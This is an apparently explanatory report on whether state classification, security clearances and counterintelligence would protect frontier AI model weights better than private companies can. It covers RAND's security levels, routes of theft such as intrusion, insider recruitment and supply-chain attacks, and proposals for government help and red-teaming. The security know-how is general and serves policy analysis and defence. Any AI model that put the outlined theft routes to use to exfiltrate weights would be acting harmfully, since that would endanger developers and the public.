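# Whether classification, clearances and counterintelligence make frontier AI model weights more secure

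## What model weights are and what a state can add to their protection

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. During training, computers adjust billions of them until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can then run the model. The weights of a frontier model, one at least as capable as the best models of its time, are therefore worth stealing. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, counts well-resourced states among the attackers it expects.

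Some people want governments to guard model weights as they guard weapons designs, by classifying them, limiting access to people with security clearances, and having a counterintelligence service watch for spies. Others doubt that this would make the weights harder to steal than a serious private company can make them. The dispute depends on technical facts about weights and on what a government has that a company lacks.

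### Weights, and the knowledge behind them

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, estimated that frontier models' weight files were terabytes in size and expected them to grow. Its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, came from an outsider's estimate in a recorded interview, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than any exact number.

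The size of model weights helps defenders because a larger file takes longer to copy out. A thief can copy a two-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 27 minutes. If hardware caps the link at one megabit per second, the same copy takes 185 days, which gives defenders more time to notice. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about such caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not hinder legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

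Stealing one copy is enough because nearly all the cost of a model lies in making it. RAND cited estimates, now old, of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). A thief avoids the training cost and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can also run the model without the company's filters and monitoring. Once copies circulate, no one can recall them. RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models by early 2024, citing press reports about a Meta model and a Mistral model.

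Algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train and run a model well, are a different kind of secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) treats them separately and uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, as an example. A spy who had obtained this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model he trained afterwards, provided he had the computers, data and engineers to use it. Such gains add up. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months.

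Insights are found in code, documents, chat channels and people's heads, and a good one may fit into a few sentences. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party could give away something as valuable as the attention mechanism behind modern language models. A company can keep its weights on a few closely monitored systems, but to protect insights it has to control who talks to whom. Of the protections a state could add, this is the one it has practised most and the one that would hurt research most. Stolen weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

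### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by what they can bring to a single operation, and labels them OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity". Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Resources for one operation, at most roughly | One measure at this level |
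|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | A log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with little money and a lot of access | An interface through which staff use the weights without being able to copy them freely |
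| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The gap between SL4 and SL5 matters most here. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. It is correspondingly more cautious about the defence, saying that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of what it faces, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

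In 2024 RAND judged that SL5, the highest security level it had defined for companies, was not yet attainable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets.

RAND based its security levels on published cases and interviews with about thirty experts from government, security firms and AI companies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels therefore reflect informed opinion rather than test results.

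### Classification, clearance and counterintelligence

Classification is a formal government decision that disclosing certain information would harm national security. The United States has three levels, ranked by the harm officials expect from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some material, much of it about intelligence sources and methods, is further restricted as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to it.

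A security clearance is a government's finding, after an investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. Clearance holders must also need a particular document for their current work before they can see it, a rule called need-to-know. Compartmentation applies the same idea to a whole project by dividing the work so that each person sees only a part. A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that the government has approved for handling this kind of information. It is built to resist eavesdropping, guards or locks control entry, and people must leave their phones outside.

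Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, deceiving and stopping foreign intelligence services. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads this work inside the United States. A company's security team looks for intruders in its own network. Counterintelligence officers can also act against the foreign service itself, by following a suspected officer, feeding him false material or recruiting a source in his service.

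Companies can imitate much of this by contract and engineering. For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartments with codewords and separate non-disclosure agreements at level 3. At level 4 they add cryptographic separation between compartments, rules on foreign travel, duties to report relationships, and "canary traps", which are false details planted to identify a leaker if they turn up elsewhere. They ask for cleared staff only at level 5, and even there they accept an equivalent check. The practices of secrecy are therefore separable from the legal status of a classified secret, and much of the argument is about which of the two provides the protection.

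### Routes of theft

RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories, and finds that attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. Most of the 38 fall under five routes.

In a remote intrusion, the attacker exploits a software flaw or a stolen password, moves from machine to machine until he reaches the weights, and sends them out. Most of the defence falls to the company, which can keep few copies of the weights, limit the connections to them, plant decoy systems that only an intruder would touch, and pay skilled outsiders to attack its systems. An intelligence agency can sometimes read the attacker's communications, which the company cannot do, and may learn which foreign service is planning an attack and with which tools. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become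 public, so a company that plans from published incidents is missing many of the most serious cases. Foreign intelligence is therefore the clearest thing a state can add, and officials could pass on a warning without classifying any of the company's files.

A foreign intelligence service may prefer to recruit somebody who already has access to the weights, or to place a candidate among the applicants. A company can interview applicants, check references and search public records. It can also limit how many people may touch the weights, require two people for each sensitive action, and monitor behaviour on its machines. Some of RAND's experts said access should be cut to the low tens of people, while others called that neither necessary nor feasible. Government investigators can also compare an applicant's account with tax, border, police and intelligence records that no employer may search.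 If someone comes under suspicion, the employer can dismiss and sue them, while the state can ask a court for a wiretap or bring espionage charges. It is less clear how many spies these powers catch, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call cleared personnel a more direct but "still imperfect" defence against planted staff.

Physical attacks range from doctoring a cable to breaking in, and include reading the faint electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. Any rich company can arrange guards, searches and a ban on phones. Shielded and accredited facilities are harder to set up because government has the expertise and grants the approval, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that building and accrediting them can take years. Some workshop participants with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that such facilities were worth it, while most of those from the intelligence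 world thought them essential against states. An outsider can't tell whether the intelligence group knows of attacks that the other has never seen or is simply used to the buildings.

A thief can bypass a company's defenses through its suppliers, by corrupting open-source code or a server component that the company will install, or a contractor it will hire. Companies can keep an inventory of their software, freeze versions, audit what they import and buy hardware from several sources. But they are unlikely to know whether a particular factory or distributor works with a foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies might know, and governments can bar a supplier from a whole market.

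Last, a rival can copy some of a model's ability by training its own model on answers from the service the company sells, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) records one illicit case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models.

An attacker needs only one of these routes, so strong protection on one does not make up for weak protection on another. Keeping the weights in a SCIF does not prevent theft if a second copy sits on a research server with an old password. A company with excellent engineers is still vulnerable if it knows little about the people it hires. The state's distinctive contributions are mainly in personnel vetting, physical security and intelligence about attackers. It has no comparable monopoly in software security, which makes up much of the daily work.

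### Where company security stood in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published fairly detailed information about its own security, though this does not show what its rivals do. In May 2025 it activated a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In its 2025 report on them, Anthropic describes the security half as protecting the weights against non-state attackers, with limits on outbound bandwidth, control over the software on staff machines, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions.

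That same month the company narrowed the range of attackers the standard covers. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, ASL-3 had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders paid or controlled by a state. Since 14 May 2025 it has excluded all state-compromised insiders, and sophisticated insiders of any kind. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk in question came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the model's safeguards) would bring about sooner than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This may be right about amateurs trying to make poisons, but for espionage it leaves out the insiders a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit. ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which does count insiders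 among the attackers to stop.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 on 8 July. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but writes that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that the old policy had presented some of these recommendations as commitments. As an exception, Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating AI research. The delay would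 last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.

Even the recommended level is only SL4, which covers the ordinary operations of leading intelligence services. A great power's top-priority operations fall under SL5.

Anthropic plans to do more than it has promised. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it sets 1 July 2027 as the target for a broad hardening of its internal systems, and aims to make "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. It also thinks it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, so the hardening could come after the models that most need protection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes for working on air-gapped machines, which have no outside connection,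 to measure the effect on productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It had given less attention to the matching physical security.

RAND argues in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* that highly secure sites for running models could be built today with proven technology, if users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. This is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 verdict on SL5, though the constraints rule out most commercial work.

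Offensive cyber ability complicates weight security because a model that is good at breaking into networks is more valuable to thieves and could also help them steal. Anthropic's policy does not include this ability among its threat models, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, identifies it as the biggest driver of change throughout the assessment, including the appendix on weight security.

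Outside judgements of AI companies' security are mostly unfavourable. RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier companies had not yet comprehensively adopted its urgent measures, such as centralising copies of the weights and running insider-threat programmes, most of which it thought feasible within about a year. The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues the claim in the title, and the first example is China's theft of designs for the F-35 fighter. The F-35 was a government programme, so the theft is evidence of weak security in states at least as much as in start-ups. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in late March 2026 security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic items open to anyone with the right web address. The items were in the system that manages the company's web content, so the lapse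 is weak evidence about the security of the weights, but it shows that a company with published security standards can still expose unpublished material through carelessness.

The promises, target dates, named controls and that lapse are on record. Which of RAND's security levels any laboratory would reach under a serious attack by a capable state is guesswork, and companies withhold details that would help, Anthropic partly to avoid informing attackers. Whether a foreign intelligence service already has a copy of a frontier model is also unknown. RAND notes that most state-grade intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them, so the absence of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened.

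### The comparison that matters

A fair test compares the same model weights in two settings, with the same appeal to a foreign intelligence service and the same daily workload. In the first, a company holds the weights and has centralised its copies, throttled outbound traffic, compartmentalised its staff and hired people with experience of defending against intelligence agencies. In the second, the weights are classified and protected by cleared staff, a SCIF and counterintelligence officers. Comparing state secrecy with a careless start-up would exaggerate its benefits. So would comparing an isolated government system with a busy commercial service and attributing the effects of isolation to classification.

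The comparison cannot assume that state security works. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies, alongside Google and Microsoft, among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

In a third arrangement, the state could give a private laboratory warnings about foreign operations, checks against government records and advice on secure buildings, while the laboratory kept ownership of its files. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues in general terms for helping the industry. Classification would also make clearance a legal condition of access and expose people who disclose secrets to criminal liability. Anyone who wants classification on top of such help has to show what these legal measures would add.

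## The case for putting frontier weights under state secrecy

The present debate goes back to June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs" he argues that American AI laboratories are leaking their most important secrets to China and can't stop the leaks without the government. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first among its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. AGI means AI that matches or beats people at every mental task.

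The Commission's recommendation is about getting to AGI first, and speed can conflict with secrecy. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, nevertheless count the recommendation among the calls for the government to secure AI research. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security, and spent a year studying how a government-backed project might succeed or fail.

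*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) makes the most direct call for classification. Jason Ross Arnold is an unlikely advocate of more government secrecy, because he is a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of too much of it. He proposes three tiers. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety information, but the state would enforce secrecy for the models' weights and new algorithms. High-risk models, and the methods for building them, would become state secrets under a new classification system. They would be kept in data centres that the government audits and handled by cleared staff. A task force of laboratory executives, scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between tiers, based on abilities such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning.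 Arnold doubts that a full Manhattan Project is necessary.

These writers all assume that the weights will have decisive military value, that a top intelligence service will try to steal them, and that a company cannot withstand such a service alone. They also assume that the state has tools no company can buy, and that competing companies spend too little on security.

### What a stolen model would be worth

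Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China, but he fears the theft of a later model that can do AI research itself. Whoever holds such a model can run many copies of it to find better methods, use those methods to build a better AI researcher, and repeat. He expects this "intelligence explosion" to end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and to decide military competition. A government that stole the weights at the start could launch its own explosion, even if it had been far behind. The leader would then lose the time it needs for caution, because Aschenbrenner thinks making such systems safe requires a lead of more like one or two years than one or two months.

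Anthropic's view that automated research could come as soon as early 2027 is one part of this argument that can be checked against events, though a company that sells AI has an interest in saying so. The claim that a lead in AI research would decide a military contest cannot be tested without such a contest. Theft also would not necessarily erase the whole lead. Harris and Harris point out that two countries with the same weights can get different results, because the one with more computers can run the model for longer and in more copies.

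Aschenbrenner thinks algorithmic secrets matter even more than weights for now. He estimates that algorithmic progress adds half an order of magnitude a year, roughly tripling what a given computer can achieve, which fits the historical halving of computing needs every eight months. At that rate, two years of secrets are worth as much as a computing cluster ten times larger, and four years of secrets are worth as much as one a hundred times larger. He predicted that the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether he was right.

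Harris and Harris credit three techniques in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, with raising computing efficiency more than tenfold. DeepSeek published all three. Harris and Harris also call Chinese laboratories genuine contenders even without espionage. If they are right, secrecy protects a smaller lead than Aschenbrenner supposed.

### Whether foreign services will try, and whether they already have

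It is easy to accept that skilled attackers can breach well-protected systems. Aschenbrenner's examples include breaking into a nuclear weapons programme on an isolated network and copying 22 million security clearance files from the US government, which he recommends as the protector of frontier weights. He expects AI to become every intelligence agency's first priority once governments grasp its importance. In 2024 he thought China had probably not yet grasped it, which gave laboratories some time.

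Officials have also supplied striking figures. Arnold cites former FBI director Christopher Wray, who said the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours, though some of those investigations will have found nothing. RAND took another of Wray's statements to imply that China has more than 175,000 hackers. He made that statement in testimony to the House subcommittee that handles the FBI's funding, so he had an interest in stressing the threat, though he may have been right.

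Harris and Harris go much further and write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. Their later report draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, most of them unnamed, and they blacked out many passages. The public evidence of penetration is mainly a former defence official's judgement, a researcher's account of a joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, and an inference from weak security. Harris and Harris advise readers to assume that China has every algorithmic secret and has passed them all to its own companies, though they add in a footnote that they have no specific information about which companies.

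Outsiders can't check the claim because it is anonymously sourced. Anonymity doesn't show that the claim is wrong, since people who know of such thefts often can't speak openly. A prosecution or a laboratory's own disclosure could confirm it, but it is hard to imagine public evidence that would refute it. Gladstone also repeatedly offers private briefings in the text, which gives it some interest in the problem being large.

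The three texts also share evidence, so they are not three independent sources. Arnold takes most of his evidence about laboratories from Gladstone. His comparison of their security to Swiss cheese repeats the words of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whom Aschenbrenner quotes. Andreessen then said that China was downloading American AI research every night, but called this his own assumption.

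### Companies on their own

The premise that a government project would protect weights better than a determined private company matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. Aschenbrenner grants that private firms can keep valuable secrets. Employees of quantitative trading firms told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep it. He thinks AI laboratories could reach that standard and probably resist ordinary economic espionage. He relies on one unnamed security expert for the case in which China made stealing the weights a top priority. The expert estimated that China would still probably get them despite an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10 per cent. This estimate does compare a serious company with the state, but it comes without a method,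 a track record or a description of the government project.

The people Harris and Harris interviewed gave more detail and were less encouraging about what the government could do. One former cyber operator said that computing clusters at the time were nowhere near SL5 and that the companies lacked the skills to get there. He thought the government could do it, but that it would be a "mega-project", and he knew of no ultra-secure project of that size. An expert who works with the laboratories estimated that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings. Their accounts suggest that the government, too, would have to invent much of the solution.

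Some of Gladstone's most alarming material comes from a former OpenAI researcher, who described two flaws that together would have let someone access the weights of the company's most valuable model and copy them out unnoticed. He said the company knew about both and left them open for months. If he is right, OpenAI was careless, but a company can fix flaws like these without security clearances.

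Independent expert judgement doesn't establish the premise either. RAND's experts disagreed about the strongest attackers, and its scores for the feasibility of each attack assume an average technology company with only basic defences, equivalent to SL1, so they can't show that a well-defended laboratory would be breached.

### What only a state can do

Aschenbrenner writes that a government can subject employees to intense vetting, threaten them with prison for leaking, guard data centres and draw on what agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) know about state attacks. He imagines isolated data centres, guarded like the most secure military bases, for both training and running models. Researchers would work in SCIFs under constant monitoring, and the NSA would keep testing the defences by attacking them. He adds that he has never worked in that field and can't give a proper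 account of what it would take.

Harris and Harris also argue for offensive action. The special forces and intelligence veterans they interviewed insisted that defences alone would not be enough, and that a project would need a counterintelligence team operating against foreign services from the first day. They also want defences good enough to reveal who is behind an attack, so that the United States can threaten retaliation. A company can neither run these operations nor make that threat. Offensive action is the most distinctive contribution a state can make, though veterans of such operations are likely to rate them highly, and their successes are mostly secret.

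Sabotage can lead to theft, because if an adversary wrecks a secure data centre, the developers must stop work or move the weights somewhere less secure. Gladstone's informants described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that would close a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Gladstone removed the method from the public version of its report. It estimated that the remedy would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which any frontier laboratory could pay once somebody had told it what to fix.

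Harris and Harris criticise the government's vetting, the tool that Aschenbrenner names first. Security professionals told them that the process for a Top Secret clearance is too slow and ignores useful information, some of it public. Investigators may not know about a person's criminal record in one county after that person moves to another. Harris and Harris think well-chosen private firms can do better background checks faster, and would have the government certify the results. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some in government, also doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would limit its role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

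Aschenbrenner's main historical example has a similar weakness. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi withheld measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. According to Aschenbrenner, he did so because his colleague Leo Szilard and others pressed him to. German scientists, who had measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead. The episode is good evidence for secrecy, but the scientists kept the secret themselves, without a classification order.

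### Competition and underinvestment

Aschenbrenner calls poor security a tragedy of the commons. A laboratory that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown to protect its work bears the delay alone and may fall behind its rivals, but the benefit, a longer American lead, is shared with those rivals and the rest of the country. Each company therefore avoids the slowdown, although the country would gain if all of them accepted it. He would rather have research at 90 per cent speed and keep the results than lose everything.

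That comparison assumes that theft is certain without the measures and impossible with them. Suppose the chance of theft is 50 per cent without them, and that theft would wipe out the lead. A 10 per cent slowdown is then worthwhile if the measures cut the risk below about 44 per cent. A measure that halves the speed of research is at best no worse than doing nothing, and only if it rules out theft. The commons argument is therefore strong for precautions that slow research only slightly, and much weaker for a regime of SCIFs and isolated networks. Aschenbrenner replies that the government will eventually impose such a regime anyway, and that laboratories will lose less time if they tighten security in stages.

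The public evidence of the incentive problem is good. Anthropic has refused to commit alone to the security it recommends for the whole industry, as we would expect if the argument were right. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment, which is hard to justify to investors when competitors are spending on better models. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that executives probably expect no more than a minor penalty for bad security, though he said this was a guess. Companies have commercial reasons to protect their models, but those reasons don't account for the harm to everyone else.

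Other industries have faced the same problem. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, that government agencies and industry bodies set up because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. Addressing the problem does not require making the weights a state secret, because a rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of adopting protections first, and public money can pay for the rest. Arnold himself wants the government to share the cost.

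### What RAND said about government help

Advocates of state control often cite RAND's 2024 study, which Aschenbrenner calls the best public resource on the subject. The study claims only that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes the broader claim that preventing theft by states or other well-resourced attackers may be impossible without government assistance.

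RAND's claim doesn't imply classification or state ownership. Its 2024 study covered only measures that AI organisations could take themselves, not government action. Mitch and colleagues, also at RAND, later compared four ways to govern AI security, none of which is state ownership. In the strictest, Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could set standards for defending against state attackers, inspect laboratories, test their defences and suspend their operations. The researchers expect this to give the most security and impose the heaviest burden. In the loosest, companies would regulate themselves but could get intelligence, government penetration testing and access to official vetting programmes. The researchers rate its security as low because it would help only the firms that chose to take part, and only in some areas. These ratings are judgements, since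 none of the four exists for AI.

Sella Nevo, first author on the 2024 study, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5. The programme, set out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, is meant to give both the government and American industry the option of using that level of protection. The Cipher Brief's case for helping the industry likewise starts from the claim that companies can't secure their models alone, but people can accept that claim and still reject classification.

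Hastings-Woodhouse considers the most extreme option, a single AGI project under direct government control, without saying whether it would be a good idea. She notes that the president might be able to create one without formally nationalising any company by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to accept defence contracts. It is contested whether the law would allow this. She warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does, and she wants the project to prepare for emergencies, including theft of the model weights.

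## The case against, and the proposal of state help without classification

A person can believe that frontier weights are worth stealing, that China wants them and that companies spend too little on guarding them, and still expect classification to do little good. Sceptics first point to well-guarded secrets that states have lost, such as the 22 million clearance files and the F-35 designs. But outsiders hear about failures far more often than about attacks that agencies stopped, so these cases don't show how often protection fails.

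Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to defend a system or find its flaws. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses a presidential memorandum of June 2026. In that assessment, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a large customer for a technology that it did not design and cannot replicate. If only cleared people could work on the weights, the government would have to clear the engineers who built them or do without their help. Outside researchers who might have spotted a flaw in the defences would never see the design.

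A declared state project may also draw more attacks. Suppose a laboratory faces five serious attempts at theft, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. If classification halves the chance for each attempt but the announcement doubles the number of attempts, the overall chance is 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how an increase in attacks can cancel almost all the benefit of better defence.

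Weights are also valuable only if someone runs them. Attackers can try to exploit every connection through which customers or researchers reach a model. If a government protected the weights by cutting all these connections, it would give up most of the model's commercial value.

The argument survives the loss of any one of these premises, but it has a weakness. A private laboratory also loses users when it isolates its network and internal critics when it divides its staff into compartments. Sceptics need to show that classification makes these losses worse than the same measures would under an ordinary employment contract. The premises also do not show that a company can defend itself against a top intelligence service without help. Someone who doubts both the company and the classified project therefore has reason to want the state's help without its secrecy rules.

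### State help for private laboratories

Under this middle position, the laboratory keeps its weights and decides who works on them, while the government helps with intelligence, vetting, testing and standards. Most of the information that stays classified belongs to the government, mainly its sources and some of its methods.

Mitch and colleagues at RAND worked out this kind of help in detail. Between January and March 2025 they interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity about which protections in RAND's security levels were hardest to put in place and where officials could help.

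Intelligence is the obvious help for a laboratory to request from the state, but an agency may lose its source if a warning gets out. The state can clear a few of the laboratory's security staff to read the full report. They have to read it in a SCIF (a secure room for classified material) and can't share it with uncleared colleagues, even though those colleagues may have to fix the problem. Alternatively, the agency can issue a "tearline", a declassified version that describes the signs of an attack but not how the agency learned of them.

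Mitch and colleagues give an example of how a tearline could work. An intelligence agency writes one about a campaign of fraudulent emails aimed at AI laboratories, and a lead federal agency passes it to their security teams. The teams search their systems and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and returns the results to the intelligence agency, which then sends more detail to the laboratories that found signs of intrusion.

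In practice such exchanges often work poorly. Interviewees said that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies offering to be contacts caused confusion. An industry expert complained that officials send too much tactical data, which firms can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. Mitch and colleagues add that companies have ignored many of the sharing platforms the government has built. A few interviews can't establish how common these failures are, but the failures weaken what looked like the strongest part of the case for state help, because an agency may know about an attack and still fail to tell the company anything it can use.

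Advocates of classification reply that if everyone who handled the weights held a clearance, agencies could brief the engineers directly. But the government could clear these people without classifying the weights. Microsoft and Google already receive classified intelligence as private companies.

Government "red teams" test a network's security by trying to break in as an attacker would. Some use classified intelligence to copy the methods of particular foreign services. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency, spent eight months on a red-team exercise against another federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. A laboratory may hesitate to let officials into its network, since they might see its trade secrets or find flaws that lead to regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in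 which the attackers and the company's defenders work side by side. They also warn that government red teams are short of staff, and that CISA lost red-team staff in early 2025.

Vetting could take several forms. The government could run full clearance investigations on laboratory staff in sensitive jobs, which would limit the scheme to US citizens. It could instead do only part of the investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence services, and tell the employer what it found. That version could cover foreign staff but would need new legal authority. In the lightest version, the company would submit names and receive a pass or a fail for each, much as chemical plants once screened their workers against a terrorist watchlist.

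Standards are the cheapest form of state help. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's security levels SL2 to SL4 with existing security standards and found several that no standard covered in detail, including monitoring how people and programs use the weights. They want the federal standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to fill the gaps. NIST may be too slow for an industry that changes every few months, and if it hurries, it could entrench poor practices before anyone has found good ones.

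### Four ways to arrange it

Mitch and colleagues compared voluntary help with three other approaches. They rated each of the four on the security it would achieve, the likelihood that companies would comply and the burden on industry.

| Approach | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules enforced by government | A regulator set up by Congress inspects and penalises developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
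| Authorisation for federal use | Only companies that meet the standards may sell AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium writes the standards and publishes who meets them | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with state help | Companies choose their own practices and take what help they want | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are based on the interviews, published literature and the case studies of security rules in other industries. Mitch and colleagues say that there is too little public data on the regulated firms' security to determine which kind of regime protects best. They also spoke to few current employees of AI laboratories, and some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

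The histories behind the ratings give reasons for caution about both voluntary standards and official regulation. For years an industry body ran voluntary standards for the American electricity grid, and some companies did not fully follow them. The body itself lobbied for the power to punish violations, which Congress granted in 2005. But official regulators have let their programmes decay. The government's approval scheme for cloud computing became so slow that some agencies used services it had not certified. The office that enforces the security of medical records lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. Officials went more than a decade without revising the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. A regulator for AI would earn its "high" rating only if Congress kept paying for skilled staff.

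The comparison counts against purely voluntary help, which scores lowest on security. It also gives little support to classification, because the highest-rated approach leaves the weights in private hands and none of its tools requires a classification order. Secrecy law applies only under the second approach, where the government's data triggers it. A developer whose model handled Secret or Top Secret material for an agency would need the equivalent of SL5.

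### A national effort to reach SL5

RAND's Sella Nevo calls for more state involvement in his proposal for a sprint to SL5, published in a collection of policy ideas by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate two to three years of work on hardware, software, personnel, facilities and security operations. The tools would then be ready if a model turned out to matter for national security, and until that happened nobody would have to accept the delays SL5 brings.

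Much of the plan is research that a laboratory would struggle to do alone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. The Commerce Department would trace hardware and software through the supply chain and look for points where an adversary could interfere with them. Agencies would also let manufacturers license some of their technology for protecting against tampering and electronic eavesdropping, though according to the proposal, the government has held some of it back as too sensitive.

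Under the proposal, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) would test strategically important AI systems by attacking them every three months. They would exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about, physically break in, deceive staff and, in some tests, use an employee's real login. Companies would have to repair the serious weaknesses quickly. Commercial testers can't match these attacks, which may be the strongest practical argument for involving intelligence agencies. But the programme would also take up a good deal of engineers' time, so it is hard to accept that it would not by itself slow AI development.

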